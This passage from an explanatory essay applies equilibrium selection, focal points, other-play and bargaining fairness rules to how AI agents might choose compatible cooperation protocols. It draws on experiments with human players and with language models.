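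In practice *c* may be much smaller. A player who cooperates usually risks getting 0 instead of 1, but FairBot is unexploitable, so its developer risks only the cost of building it. If *c* is 0.2, building FairBot is worthwhile if the partner's program has more than a 10 percent chance of cooperating with it. A one-off cost is also spread across encounters. If equipping an agent costs 500 and it has 1,000 such encounters, *c* is 0.5 per encounter.

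The ε-grounded FairBot keeps a little of the ordinary risk because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally. Leaving aside building costs, it earns 1 − ε against DefectBot, so its deviation loss at mutual defection is ε. DefectBot earns 1 + 3ε against it, so the deviation loss at mutual cooperation is 2 − 3ε. Cooperation is risk-dominant when ε is below one half. At ε = 0.05, the loss is 0.05 at mutual defection and 1.85 at mutual cooperation, so the risk is very small.

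Aumann's objection is also weak here. A developer who plans to submit DefectBot earns 1 whether the partner submits FairBot or DefectBot, so they gain nothing by falsely promising to cooperate. If the partner might submit the ε-grounded FairBot instead, the developer gains at most 3ε from a false promise.

But the calculation includes only two options. If the partner builds a different cooperative program that doesn't work with FairBot, both developers get the fallback and have paid for their programs. The 10 percent in the example is the chance that the partner's program is compatible, which may be much lower than the chance that the partner wants to cooperate.

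### When the fallback decides

In the two-protocol game, payoff dominance doesn't select either protocol because player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B. Risk dominance doesn't either, because the product of the two players' losses from deviating is 4 for both protocols. Player 1 loses 4 and player 2 loses 1 by deviating from A, while each loses 2 by deviating from B.

The tie arises because doubling player 2's payoffs, which only changes their units, makes the game symmetric. Swapping both the players and the protocols then leaves the game unchanged, so a theory based only on mathematical structure has no basis for favouring either protocol. The Harsanyi–Selten solution is therefore the equilibrium in which both players randomize, which is worse for both than either protocol.

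A small change in one player's fallback payoff breaks the tie. Suppose player 2 gets 0.5 instead of 0 whenever the protocols do not match, perhaps because it has another supplier. Player 2's losses from a mismatch fall to 0.5 at A and 1.5 at B. The products are now 4 × 0.5 = 2 for A and 2 × 1.5 = 3 for B, so B is risk-dominant. If player 1 gets the 0.5 instead and player 2 gets 0, the products are 3.5 for A and 3 for B, so A is risk-dominant.

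The payoffs from successful cooperation are the same in all three versions. The outcome depends on how much each side would lose if cooperation failed, and it favours the player who would lose less. Developers who expect others to choose by risk dominance therefore have a reason to improve their own fallback, or to exaggerate how good it is.

### Why small doubts favour the less risky equilibrium

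An independent argument for the product formula comes from global games, in which each player sees only a slightly noisy estimate of the payoffs. For two-by-two games, van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that as this noise shrinks towards zero, ruling out dominated strategies step by step leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Suppose *c* is the same for both developers, and each estimates it with its own small error. Both also think *c* could be above 2, in which case neither should build FairBot, or below 0, because customers would pay extra for FairBot.

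1. A developer whose estimate is above 2 does not build FairBot.
2. A developer whose estimate is just below 2 thinks there is about an even chance that the partner's estimate is higher, in which case the partner may well not build it. The expected gain from cooperating is then at most about 1, half of the full gain of 2. This is less than the cost, so this developer doesn't build it either.
3. Both developers can foresee this, so the same reasoning applies to estimates a little lower, and so on down to 1. There, an even chance of gaining 2 just covers the cost.
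4. The same argument works upwards from 0. A developer whose estimate is just above 0 expects a gain of at least about 1 and builds FairBot, and this continues up to 1.

Each developer therefore builds FairBot if their estimate is below 1 and doesn't if it is above 1. This holds even if the errors are tiny. At *c* = 1.5, both may be nearly certain that they would gain by cooperating, but neither can be sure what the other believes about their beliefs, and so on. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) extends this reasoning to games with more than two actions. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's action in it is their best choice whenever they assign a probability of at least *p* to the others playing theirs. If *p* is low enough, given how information is distributed among the players, that equilibrium is the only one left.

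Doubts about a shared quantity, such as the price of computing, support risk dominance, but independent doubts about each company's own circumstances need not single out an equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson show this with an example in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare worth more than a share of the stag. With two hunters and a 5 percent chance, hunting stag remains an equilibrium as long as an ordinary hare is worth no more than 95 percent of a share. Developers probably face both kinds of doubt, so global games are a weaker guide to protocol choice than the theorem alone suggests.

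If the argument applies, small incentives can have a large effect. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, asks what subsidy would make joint participation the only equilibrium. In a two-player example, each player needs a subsidy equal to their cost minus half the benefit of success. With *c* = 1.4 and a benefit of 2, the subsidy is 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total. Without equilibrium selection, a funder would have to cover one developer's full cost of 1.4, so that this developer builds FairBot whatever the other does and the other then follows. The smaller subsidy works because each developer knows the other has been offered it too, so the funder must announce it publicly.

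### What people do in experiments

Early experiments suggested that people avoid risk even when everyone would gain by taking it. *When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann, describes a game designed by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depended on the smallest number in the group. Each person earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only $0.10. Over ten rounds, choices quickly fell to the worst equilibrium, in which everyone chose 1.

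The exceptions are encouraging for conditional programs. When the experimenters removed the penalty for choosing a number above the group's minimum, groups quickly converged on the best equilibrium. That setup closely resembles FairBot with *c* = 0, since a lone cooperator loses nothing. Pairs who played together repeatedly also reached the best outcome.

Communication also helped players coordinate on the better outcome. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested a stag hunt in which players earned 1,000 points each if both chose stag, while a player who chose hare always earned 800. Without communication, players mostly chose hare. One-way messages still left a significant number of coordination failures, but two-way messages eliminated them. In this game, as in the one with FairBot, players had nothing to gain by misleading their partners.

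Larger data sets show that neither criterion predicts behaviour well. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. In sessions where hare was risk-dominant, the share of participants choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from none to all.

The researchers then had 70 people play 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. They compared the results with the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability of the partner choosing hare that still leaves stag worth choosing. Stag is risk-dominant when this probability is above one half. In the game with FairBot and DefectBot, FairBot's basin has size 1 − *c*/2. The table shows 8 of the 16 games, along with the value of *c* that would give FairBot a basin of the same size.

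| Basin of attraction of stag | Chose stag in round 15 | Equivalent *c* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 | 9% | 1.82 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 1.60 |
| 0.33 | 10% | 1.33 |
| 0.47 | 19% | 1.05 |
| 0.53 | 40% | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.68 | 96% | 0.63 |
| 0.77 | 97% | 0.47 |

Cooperation was high in every game with a basin of 0.6 or more, but it did not show the jump at 0.5 that risk dominance would predict. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on the group. In a game with a basin of 0.57, more than 90 percent of the people in one session ended up choosing stag, but less than 20 percent did in another. People also chose stag much more often when they played a single game instead of 16 at once, even in a game where hare was risk-dominant. Payoffs alone therefore do not determine whether people play it safe, and the percentages in the table are best read as a rough guide for developers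 who want a margin of safety.

Other results fit neither criterion. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the participants chose its strategy. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) found that changing the payoffs of a dominated strategy, one that a player should never use, could change which equilibrium people reached. Their participants seemed to start out thinking the other player might choose a cooperative strategy even if it was dominated. Programs that nobody has good reason to submit, such as CooperateBot, may likewise influence developers.

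Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. However, all of this evidence comes from people playing for small stakes, and most of them could not talk to each other. Developers usually can, and they can also show each other code.

### Where calculation is not enough

Risk dominance requires developers to know each other's payoffs, including the fallbacks. Suppose each player in the two-protocol game gets 0.5 from a mismatch, but knows only their own fallback and assumes the other's is 0. Player 1 calculates products of 3.5 for A and 3 for B, and builds A. Player 2 calculates 2 for A and 3 for B, and builds B. Both apply the formula correctly but end up with a mismatch. If they had known each other's fallbacks, both would have calculated 1.75 for A and 2.25 for B, and built B.

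Developers must also use the same theory. At *c* = 1.5, a developer who follows payoff dominance builds FairBot, and one who follows risk dominance submits DefectBot. When these programs play each other, the first developer earns −0.5 and the second earns 1.

Agreeing to choose by risk is not enough either when there are more than two players. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four theories of how to do so, which agree for two players but generally differ for more. For a protocol that gives each developer a gain of 2 if all adopt it and nothing otherwise, the table shows the highest cost *c* at which each theory selects adoption.

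| Theory | 2 developers | 3 developers | 10 developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest product of deviation losses (Güth) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risk dominance by the tracing procedure (Harsanyi and Selten) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Global games (van Damme and Carlsson) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Resistance dominance (Güth and Kalkofen) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

With three developers and a cost of 0.7, the first two theories select adoption and the last two don't. If even one developer uses either of the last two, the protocol fails for everyone. The theories agree only when the cost is very low, so reducing the cost of adoption is more reliable than hoping that every developer uses the same theory.

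Neither criterion can decide between schemes that are equally good but incompatible. Two versions of CliqueBot that differ only by a space, for example, have identical deviation losses. Developers who randomize between the two match half the time and earn 2 on average instead of 3. With ten versions, the average falls to 1.2. To do better, they need information that Harsanyi and Selten deliberately left out, such as the versions' names or which one came first.

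## Choosing the most obvious or the simplest design

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate without communicating by choosing an option that stands out to all of them for reasons other than its payoff. He called such an option a focal point. Suppose two people who cannot communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100 because they expect these numbers to stand out to the other person too.

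Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this idea in the laboratory and found that people match more often when they try to match than when they choose what they like. An experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, published in 2010, gives an idea of how much more often. Participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham chose one item from each of 14 short lists, such as five times of the week. Some only had to pick an item, some had to guess what another person had picked, and some had to try to pick the same item as a partner.

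The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen participants made the same choice. If *n* people take part and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalized index, which is about 1 for random choice and 5 for full agreement on a list of five. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people in Nottingham averaged 1.20 when picking and 2.18 when coordinating, compared with 1.12 and 1.85 in Amsterdam. On a list of five, a score of 2.18 means that two people match 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

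### Two explanations of focal points

Economists have two main explanations of how people do this. One is level-*k* theory, in which a level-0 player acts on impulse, for instance by choosing whatever catches the eye. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. If the eye-catching option is X, a level-1 player chooses X to match the level-0 player, and players at every higher level choose X too.

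In team reasoning, a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What will the other player do?" The player looks for a rule that would succeed if both players followed it, such as "choose the item that differs from the rest", and then follows it. Bardsley and colleagues tested team reasoning against level-*k* theory in two cities, but the results from one city mainly supported team reasoning and those from the other mainly supported level-*k* theory.

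The theories can therefore make different predictions even when both players earn the same from every match. Focal points are fragile when each player prefers a different option.

### When the obvious option favours one side

In 2008, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked pairs of people to choose between options labelled X and Y, where X stands out. A pair earned nothing unless both chose the same option. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (2019), van Elten and Penczynski repeated the games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The table shows how often two randomly matched players would coordinate.

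| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 50% |

Tossing a coin would give 50 percent. A 2 percent difference in payoffs was therefore enough to remove all the benefit of the obvious label. In the original experiment, people did worse than chance.

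The students in Germany also had to explain their suggestions in writing to a teammate, and their explanations show why this happened. Among messages that contained some strategic reasoning, more than 95 percent started from the labels when payoffs were equal, but fewer than 11 percent did in the three unequal games. Most writers in those games assumed instead that an unreflective opponent would go for their own higher payoff. In the second game, that means Y for player 1 and X for player 2. Level-1 players expect this and give in, so player 1 chooses X, player 2 chooses Y, and they mismatch. One student in player 2's position went a step further, expecting the other side to think that "for 4ct one can also give in", and therefore suggested X, which works only if player 1 does give in.

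Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes improved coordination on the obvious label when payoffs were symmetric but made no difference when payoffs were asymmetric.

In these games, one player earns more than the other, and the players also disagree about which option is better. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, separated these features in an experiment with 200 participants. Each player claimed one of two discs on a board, and both earned nothing if they claimed the same disc. The obvious solution was for each to take the nearer disc. In one version, both discs were worth more to one player than to the other, so the outcome was unequal but neither player cared which disc they got. At the most extreme values, one player earned £17 and the other £4. Across all the values tested, 87 to 96 percent of those who claimed a single disc took the near one,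 whichever player the inequality favoured.

Players took the near disc much less often when one disc was worth more to both of them, which put their interests in conflict. In versions without a near disc, 21 percent claimed the better disc when the values were £10 and £11, and 73 percent did when the values were £4 and £17. At those rates, two players would choose different discs about 33 percent of the time in the first case and 39 percent in the second. Both are below the 50 percent they would achieve by tossing coins, because too few players claimed the better disc in the first case and too many did in the second.

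For protocol choice, this suggests that a well-known design can favour one side and still succeed if no rival design favours the other. In the two-protocol game, player 2 would probably accept protocol A, with payoffs of (4, 1), if it were the only one available. Once protocol B exists, with payoffs of (2, 2), being well known may not be enough for A to succeed. B's equal payoffs give it an advantage. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) found that people reason more readily as a team when the option that is best for the team also gives more equal payoffs than the others. But A has the larger total, so whether B is best for the team depends on how the players weigh total against equality.

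### What could stand out among programs

Options tend to stand out if they are unique, central or extreme in some respect. Several cooperative programs meet one of these conditions.

Developers might choose the first published design. That would favour CliqueBot, which goes back to 1984. But "first" depends on what one counts, since Tennenholtz's paper on program equilibrium came out in 2004 and the paper on FairBot in 2014. A developer might also choose whatever a textbook presents as the standard solution. This works if the other developer has read the same textbook, but a logician and an economist may well have read different ones.

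The equal division, (3, 3), has a stronger claim to being the obvious choice. The two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here are in identical positions, so any argument for the division (3.4, 1.8) is equally an argument for (1.8, 3.4). Among the efficient divisions, only (3, 3) stays the same when the players are swapped. Developers can use this symmetry to choose an outcome, but it doesn't determine which program to use, and it offers no guidance when the players' positions differ.

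Obvious signals between programs are also easy to fake. In the AXRP interview, Filan describes a tournament in which many programs cooperated if they found text in their opponent's code that by itself would mean "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which the winning program contained words that other programs looked for, but it defected anyway. A focal point helps honest developers coordinate, but their programs still need a way to check what a partner will do.

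### Why the shortest program is a poor guide

Simplicity seems more objective than obviousness, since anyone can count a program's characters. The simplest programs, CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore the opponent's code. Of the two, only DefectBot is in equilibrium with itself, so developers who each choose the shortest program with that property end up defecting against each other.

The developer therefore has to find the shortest program that cooperates with its own copy and cannot be exploited. This is probably CliqueBot, which only has to compare two texts. There is some evidence that people find it independently, since Oesterheld says in the AXRP interview that researchers reinvented the program game about three times after 1984 and that all the early papers arrived at this program. But CliqueBot is also the most brittle cooperative design, because two developers who both choose it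 will still fail to cooperate if their programs differ by a single character.

Even a rule to choose the shortest program can leave more than one option. If CliqueBot contains one variable with a one-letter name, there are 26 equally short versions. Two developers who choose among them at random have a 1 in 26 chance of matching, and each earns about 1.08 on average, barely more than the 1 from mutual defection. They could agree to take the first version in alphabetical order, but they would then have to share that convention too. Such ties are harmless for FairBot, because it cooperates with a copy whose variables have different names.

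Length also depends on the programming language. FairBot takes one line in a language with a built-in command for finding proofs, but thousands of characters in a language without one. The ε-grounded FairBot simulates other programs, so it needs a command for running them. Suppose the lengths are as follows.

| | Language with a proof command | Language with a command for running programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
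| FairBot | 50 characters | 5,050 characters |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3,060 characters | 60 characters |

A developer who chooses the shorter design picks FairBot in the first language and the ε-grounded FairBot in the second. These two programs happen to cooperate with each other, so the disagreement does no harm here, but developers could not count on that with other pairs of programs.

A standard result in the theory of description length limits how much the choice of language can affect a program's length. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant *c* such that every program's shortest version in the second language is at most *c* characters longer than its shortest version in the first. This is because one can write an interpreter for the first language in the second, using *c* characters, and attach the original program to it. If *c* is 5,000 in both directions, switching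 languages can change the difference between two programs' lengths by up to 10,000 characters. That hardly matters when one program is a million characters longer than the other, but cooperative programs may differ by only ten characters, and then the choice of language can determine which is simpler.

Choosing by simplicity can also lead to the wrong version of a good design. The simplest PrudentBot is the original, which needs no threshold but defects against every ε-grounded FairBot. Designers looking for the shortest text would not arrive at the threshold of one third, which is more compatible.

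### Coordinating without shared labels

Names, alphabetical order and publication dates are useful only if both sides know them. A more cautious approach is to assume that the players share the rules of the game but no labels for the options, and work out how well they can still coordinate.

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Options that a symmetry can exchange belong to the same orbit, and a player without shared labels has no basis for preferring one of them to another. In an appendix, Aharon and colleagues show that if exactly one orbit contains a single option, that option stands out as a focal point, even for players who would rank the others differently. For example, suppose players choose a number from 1 to 99 but don't know which end comes first. Reversing the order exchanges 1 with 99 and 2 with 98, but leaves 50 in place. With the numbers from 1 to 100,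 reversal exchanges 50 with 51 and leaves no number in place.

Other-play, a training method that Hengyuan Hu and colleagues published in 2020, turns this idea into a procedure. Ordinary self-play trains an agent with a copy of itself, so the two can settle on an arbitrary convention. In other-play, the copy sees the game with its labels shuffled by a randomly chosen symmetry. The agent learns the strategy *s* with the highest average payoff against relabelled versions of *s*, so it gains nothing from a convention that a stranger could not guess.

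One of Crawford and colleagues' games shows the difference. Two players each chose one of three slices of a pie. If they chose the same slice, the left or right slice paid each player 6, and the bottom slice, which had a different colour, paid each player 5.

1. An agent trained by self-play settles on the left or the right slice and earns 6 with its own copy. Two agents trained separately settle on the same slice only half the time, so they earn 3 on average.
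2. Other-play scores the left slice at 3 from the start, because the relabelled copy chooses the right slice half the time.
3. It scores the bottom slice at 5, because no symmetry of the game exchanges that slice with another. Every agent trained this way chooses the bottom slice and earns 5.

People did not reason like this. In the replication by van Elten and Penczynski, only about a quarter of the students chose the bottom slice. The coordination rate was 43 percent, compared with 35 percent in the original experiment, where the average payoff was therefore at most 2.1.

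Other-play suggests testing a program against a copy of itself after changing everything in the text that doesn't affect what the program does. If the change is a random choice among 26 variable names, CliqueBot scores about 1.08 and FairBot scores 3. Oesterheld says in the AXRP interview that researchers call FairBot and similar programs more robust than CliqueBot without having a formal definition of robustness. The relabelling test would be at least a partial definition.

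The test requires developers to agree on which features are arbitrary. Designs can also tie for the highest score and still be incompatible. For example, the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 and PrudentBot with a threshold of 0.99 each score 3 against relabelled copies of themselves, but PrudentBot defects when they meet. A tie-breaking rule would solve this, but it would be the kind of convention that other-play was meant to avoid. Two developers could instead use a public random number to choose, provided they have the same numbered list of candidates.

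Other-play also underestimates how well players can coordinate when they share labels. In the X and Y game with equal payoffs, nothing in the structure distinguishes the two options, so other-play can do no better than 50 percent. The students in Germany reached 93 percent because they saw X as the natural choice.

### What language models find obvious

Aharon and colleagues tested whether AI systems share a sense of the obvious, using the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists with more than 20 language models. Their main analysis covers seven models: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options.

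The seven models, pooled together, agreed with each other more than people did when the task was only to pick. People's tastes vary much more than models' do. The models' advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate. They still did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham did clearly better. The table shows the normalized index separately for Llama and Qwen, including results for a "culture" prompt.

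| | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

Models from the same family agree more than models from different companies do. The paper says that people stay ahead of even a single model family in Nottingham, but its table shows Llama ahead when coordinating, at 2.50 against 2.18 for people.

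The answers to individual questions explain the failures. Given five times of the week, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given five possible prizes, people chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000, while the models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

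Raising the GPT-oss models' reasoning effort from low to medium or high did not reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often produced a long justification and then chose the first item on a shuffled list.

The culture prompt, which told the model to decide as a person from Nottingham or Amsterdam would, did help. With it, the models matched or outscored people in both cities. On the times of the week, the index rose to 4.74 out of 5 because nearly every answer was Saturday night. In the guessing and coordinating tasks, the prompt also told the model that its partner was a local person instead of another language model, so the comparison mixes two changes. But scores also rose in the picking task, which involves no partner, so the local identity seems to have had some effect of its own. Two other prompts, which described in general terms what makes an option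 stand out, had little effect overall.

The last experiment adds a conflict of interest. In the Bargaining Table game, two players see a board with several discs of different values, and each separately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they assigned it to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of its value. With five discs there are 32 equilibria, one for each way of dividing them. The natural focal point is to give each disc to the nearer player. The table shows total payoffs over ten games when player 2's choices come from earlier data on university students.

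| Player 1 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

GPT-oss played much like the nearest-player rule, and both players did better than when two students played together. The greedy program earned the most because students often gave in to it, but two greedy programs would each lose 20.8. Instructing the larger GPT-oss model to maximize its own payoff lowered that payoff from 28.5 to 27.3, while instructing it to cooperate raised it to 29.1. The smaller model earned about as much as the larger one, but its human partners earned only 18.8, compared with 32.0 for the larger model's partners.

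### Whether shared training data helps

Language models learn from much of the same text, so there is some reason to expect them to find the same things obvious. The results for picking support this, and models in the same family agree more closely. Developers who build on the same model probably have the best chance of arriving at the same protocol without discussing it.

The agreement is still far too low to rely on. On a list of five, Llama's score of 2.50 means two answers match half the time. If a match is worth 3 and a mismatch is worth 1, the average is 2. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may agree more often, but extra reasoning did not help, which suggests that greater ability alone will not ensure agreement.

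A model's choice also depends on the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. Given a list of four American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, the models tended to choose whichever option came first, but nearly all chose Ontario when prompted to choose the most distinctive option. Two companies' agents can therefore choose different protocols, despite shared training data, if they see the candidates in different orders or under different instructions. A prompt that names a common reference, such as a particular textbook, might work for protocols as the culture prompt did for Nottingham, but both companies would have to use it.

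A group can also score well on its own and still choose differently from another group. With the prompt for distinctiveness, the models scored 2.86 when coordinating on the list of states, close to people's 2.88, but the people had converged on Florida and the models had not. When Aharon and colleagues mixed the answers of people and the larger GPT-oss model in the coordination task, the index fell below that of people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. A human engineer at another company therefore might not choose a protocol that every language model picks.

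## How the choice of protocol divides the gains

A cooperation protocol determines both whether the players cooperate and how much each one gets. In the two-protocol game, protocol A gives player 1 four fifths of the total, while protocol B gives each player half. A developer who argues for A because it is faster or easier to verify is also arguing for a 4-to-1 split, whether or not they intend to.

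In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use this game to show that well-meaning developers can disagree about which division is fair.

### Four standards of fairness

Suppose the players can also hold a lottery, using a random number both can see to select A with probability *q* and B otherwise. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2 + 2*q* and player 2's is 2 − *q*. The table shows how four well-known rules choose *q*. In the formulas, *u* is a player's expected payoff, *d* is their fallback (0 here), and *m* is the most they could get without pushing the other player below their fallback (4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2).

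| Rule | Formula | Choice | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Maximize *u*₁ + *u*₂, here 4 + *q* | A | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Maximize the smaller of *u*₁ − *d*₁ and *u*₂ − *d*₂ | B | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Maximize (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), here 4 + 2*q* − 2*q*² | Even lottery | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Make (*u* − *d*)/(*m* − *d*) equal for both players and as large as possible | Even lottery | 3, 1.5 |

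Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each player gets 75 percent of their maximum. Economists usually defend these rules by the axioms they satisfy:

- Under the utilitarian rule, timing doesn't matter. Players who don't yet know which of two games they will face make the same plan whether they agree before or after finding out.
- Under the egalitarian rule, new options never leave any player worse off.
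- The Nash rule doesn't depend on the units of each player's payoffs, and removing options that the players would not have chosen doesn't change the result.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is also independent of units. Its distinguishing axiom is that a player never loses when new options raise what that player can get at each level of the other's payoff.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agree here because doubling player 2's payoffs makes the game symmetric, and rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change either rule's choice. They differ once someone adds a protocol C with payoffs of (5, 0), from which player 2 gains nothing. The Nash rule still chooses the even lottery between A and B. But C raises player 1's maximum payoff to 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises the probability of A to two thirds, for payoffs of about (3.33, 1.33). Under that rule, a developer can gain by publishing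 a protocol that no partner would accept.

All four rules treat the players alike, and dropping that requirement allows many more results. A weighted Nash rule maximizes *u*₁ᵅ × *u*₂¹⁻ᵅ, where α is player 1's weight, and in this game it sets *q* to 3α − 1. A weight of one third gives B and a weight of two thirds gives A, so a developer can justify either protocol by choosing the weight. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) examines relative utilitarianism, which rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. In the two-protocol game the rescaled total is 1.5 for every lottery, so the rule ranks them all equally.

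### Why symmetric games are easier

A game is symmetric if, for every available pair of payoffs (*a*, *b*), the pair (*b*, *a*) is also available. An example is a choice between two concerts with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). An impartial welfare function ranks these two outcomes equally, because they differ only in which player gets which payoff. Tossing a fair coin to choose the concert gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5. These expected payoffs have the same total as the payoffs from either concert, but they are more equal and have a higher product.

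None of the four rules above opposes the coin toss, so developers who hold different views of fairness can all accept it. Stastny and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that all impartial welfare functions recommend it. The utilitarian rule is indifferent between the coin toss and either concert, and an impartial rule that rewarded inequality would reject the coin toss.

The two-protocol game has an outcome of (4, 1) but no outcome of (1, 4). An impartial rule must rank those two pairs equally, but impartiality doesn't determine how (4, 1) ranks against (2, 2). That ranking depends on how much of the total is worth giving up for equality, and the rules differ on this. Companies that train their agents on different welfare functions can therefore end up with agents that fail to cooperate.

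Impartiality excludes some outcomes even in asymmetric games. If the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 prefers (1, 11), but it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with 1 instead of 10.

### Fallbacks, units and misreporting

The next table shows how the division changes when one player's fallback improves.

| Fallbacks | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
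| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| 1, 0 | 4, 1 | 2.67, 1.67 | 3.5, 1.25 | 3.14, 1.43 |
| 0, 0.5 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2.5, 1.75 | 2.86, 1.57 |

Only the utilitarian rule ignores fallbacks. Under the Nash rule, player 1 gains 0.5 from a fallback of 1, even though the players never use it. Player 1 gains just as much by falsely claiming to have that fallback, if player 2 can't check.

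An outside option, which is what a player gets by giving up on the partner for good, works differently. In later versions of Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, where players take turns making offers until one accepts, an outside option matters only if it is better than what the player would get anyway. If the players would otherwise settle on the even lottery, an outside option of 1.2 doesn't help player 2. If the option is worth 1.7, player 2 would leave unless player 1 lowered the probability of A to 0.3, which gives payoffs of (2.6, 1.7).

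Units matter for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules because both compare one player's payoffs with the other's. Suppose player 2 reports every payoff as triple its true value, which turns A into (4, 3) and B into (2, 6). The utilitarian rule now chooses B, while the egalitarian rule chooses A with 80 percent probability. So players gain by exaggerating their payoffs under the utilitarian rule and by understating them under the egalitarian rule. If player 1 reports half of each true payoff, the egalitarian rule switches from B to the even lottery, and player 1's true payoff rises from 2 to 3.

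If both players misreport, they may fail to reach a deal. Suppose player 1 claims a fallback of 3.5 and player 2 claims one of 1.75. Player 1's claim requires *q* to be at least 0.75 and player 2's requires it to be at most 0.25, so no lottery satisfies both and they get nothing. Reading each other's code doesn't solve this, because the code may contain the false figures.

Common agent communication standards don't address the problem either. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol specify how agents connect and exchange messages, but don't require fair or efficient results. Economists have designed procedures in which honesty is each player's best strategy, and Albayaydh and Zhao tested two language models in an auction of this kind, 30 times each. One model always bid its exact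 true value. The other usually bid close to its true value but matched it in only 3.3 percent of trials. The right bidder won every trial, so these errors didn't reduce efficiency, but developers can't assume that an agent will be honest just because honesty is its best strategy.

### Power, information and delay

Political scientists have had a similar debate about treaties. In the 1980s, many treated international cooperation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the main danger was cheating. Stephen Krasner objected in 1991 that in global communications, states mostly disagreed about which efficient arrangement to choose. He argued that power determined where they ended up on the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient outcomes. States created no common rules for radio broadcasting, where power was unequal and they did not agree on basic principles. They did create rules for allocating radio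 frequencies, which no state could settle alone, and those rules changed as power shifted.

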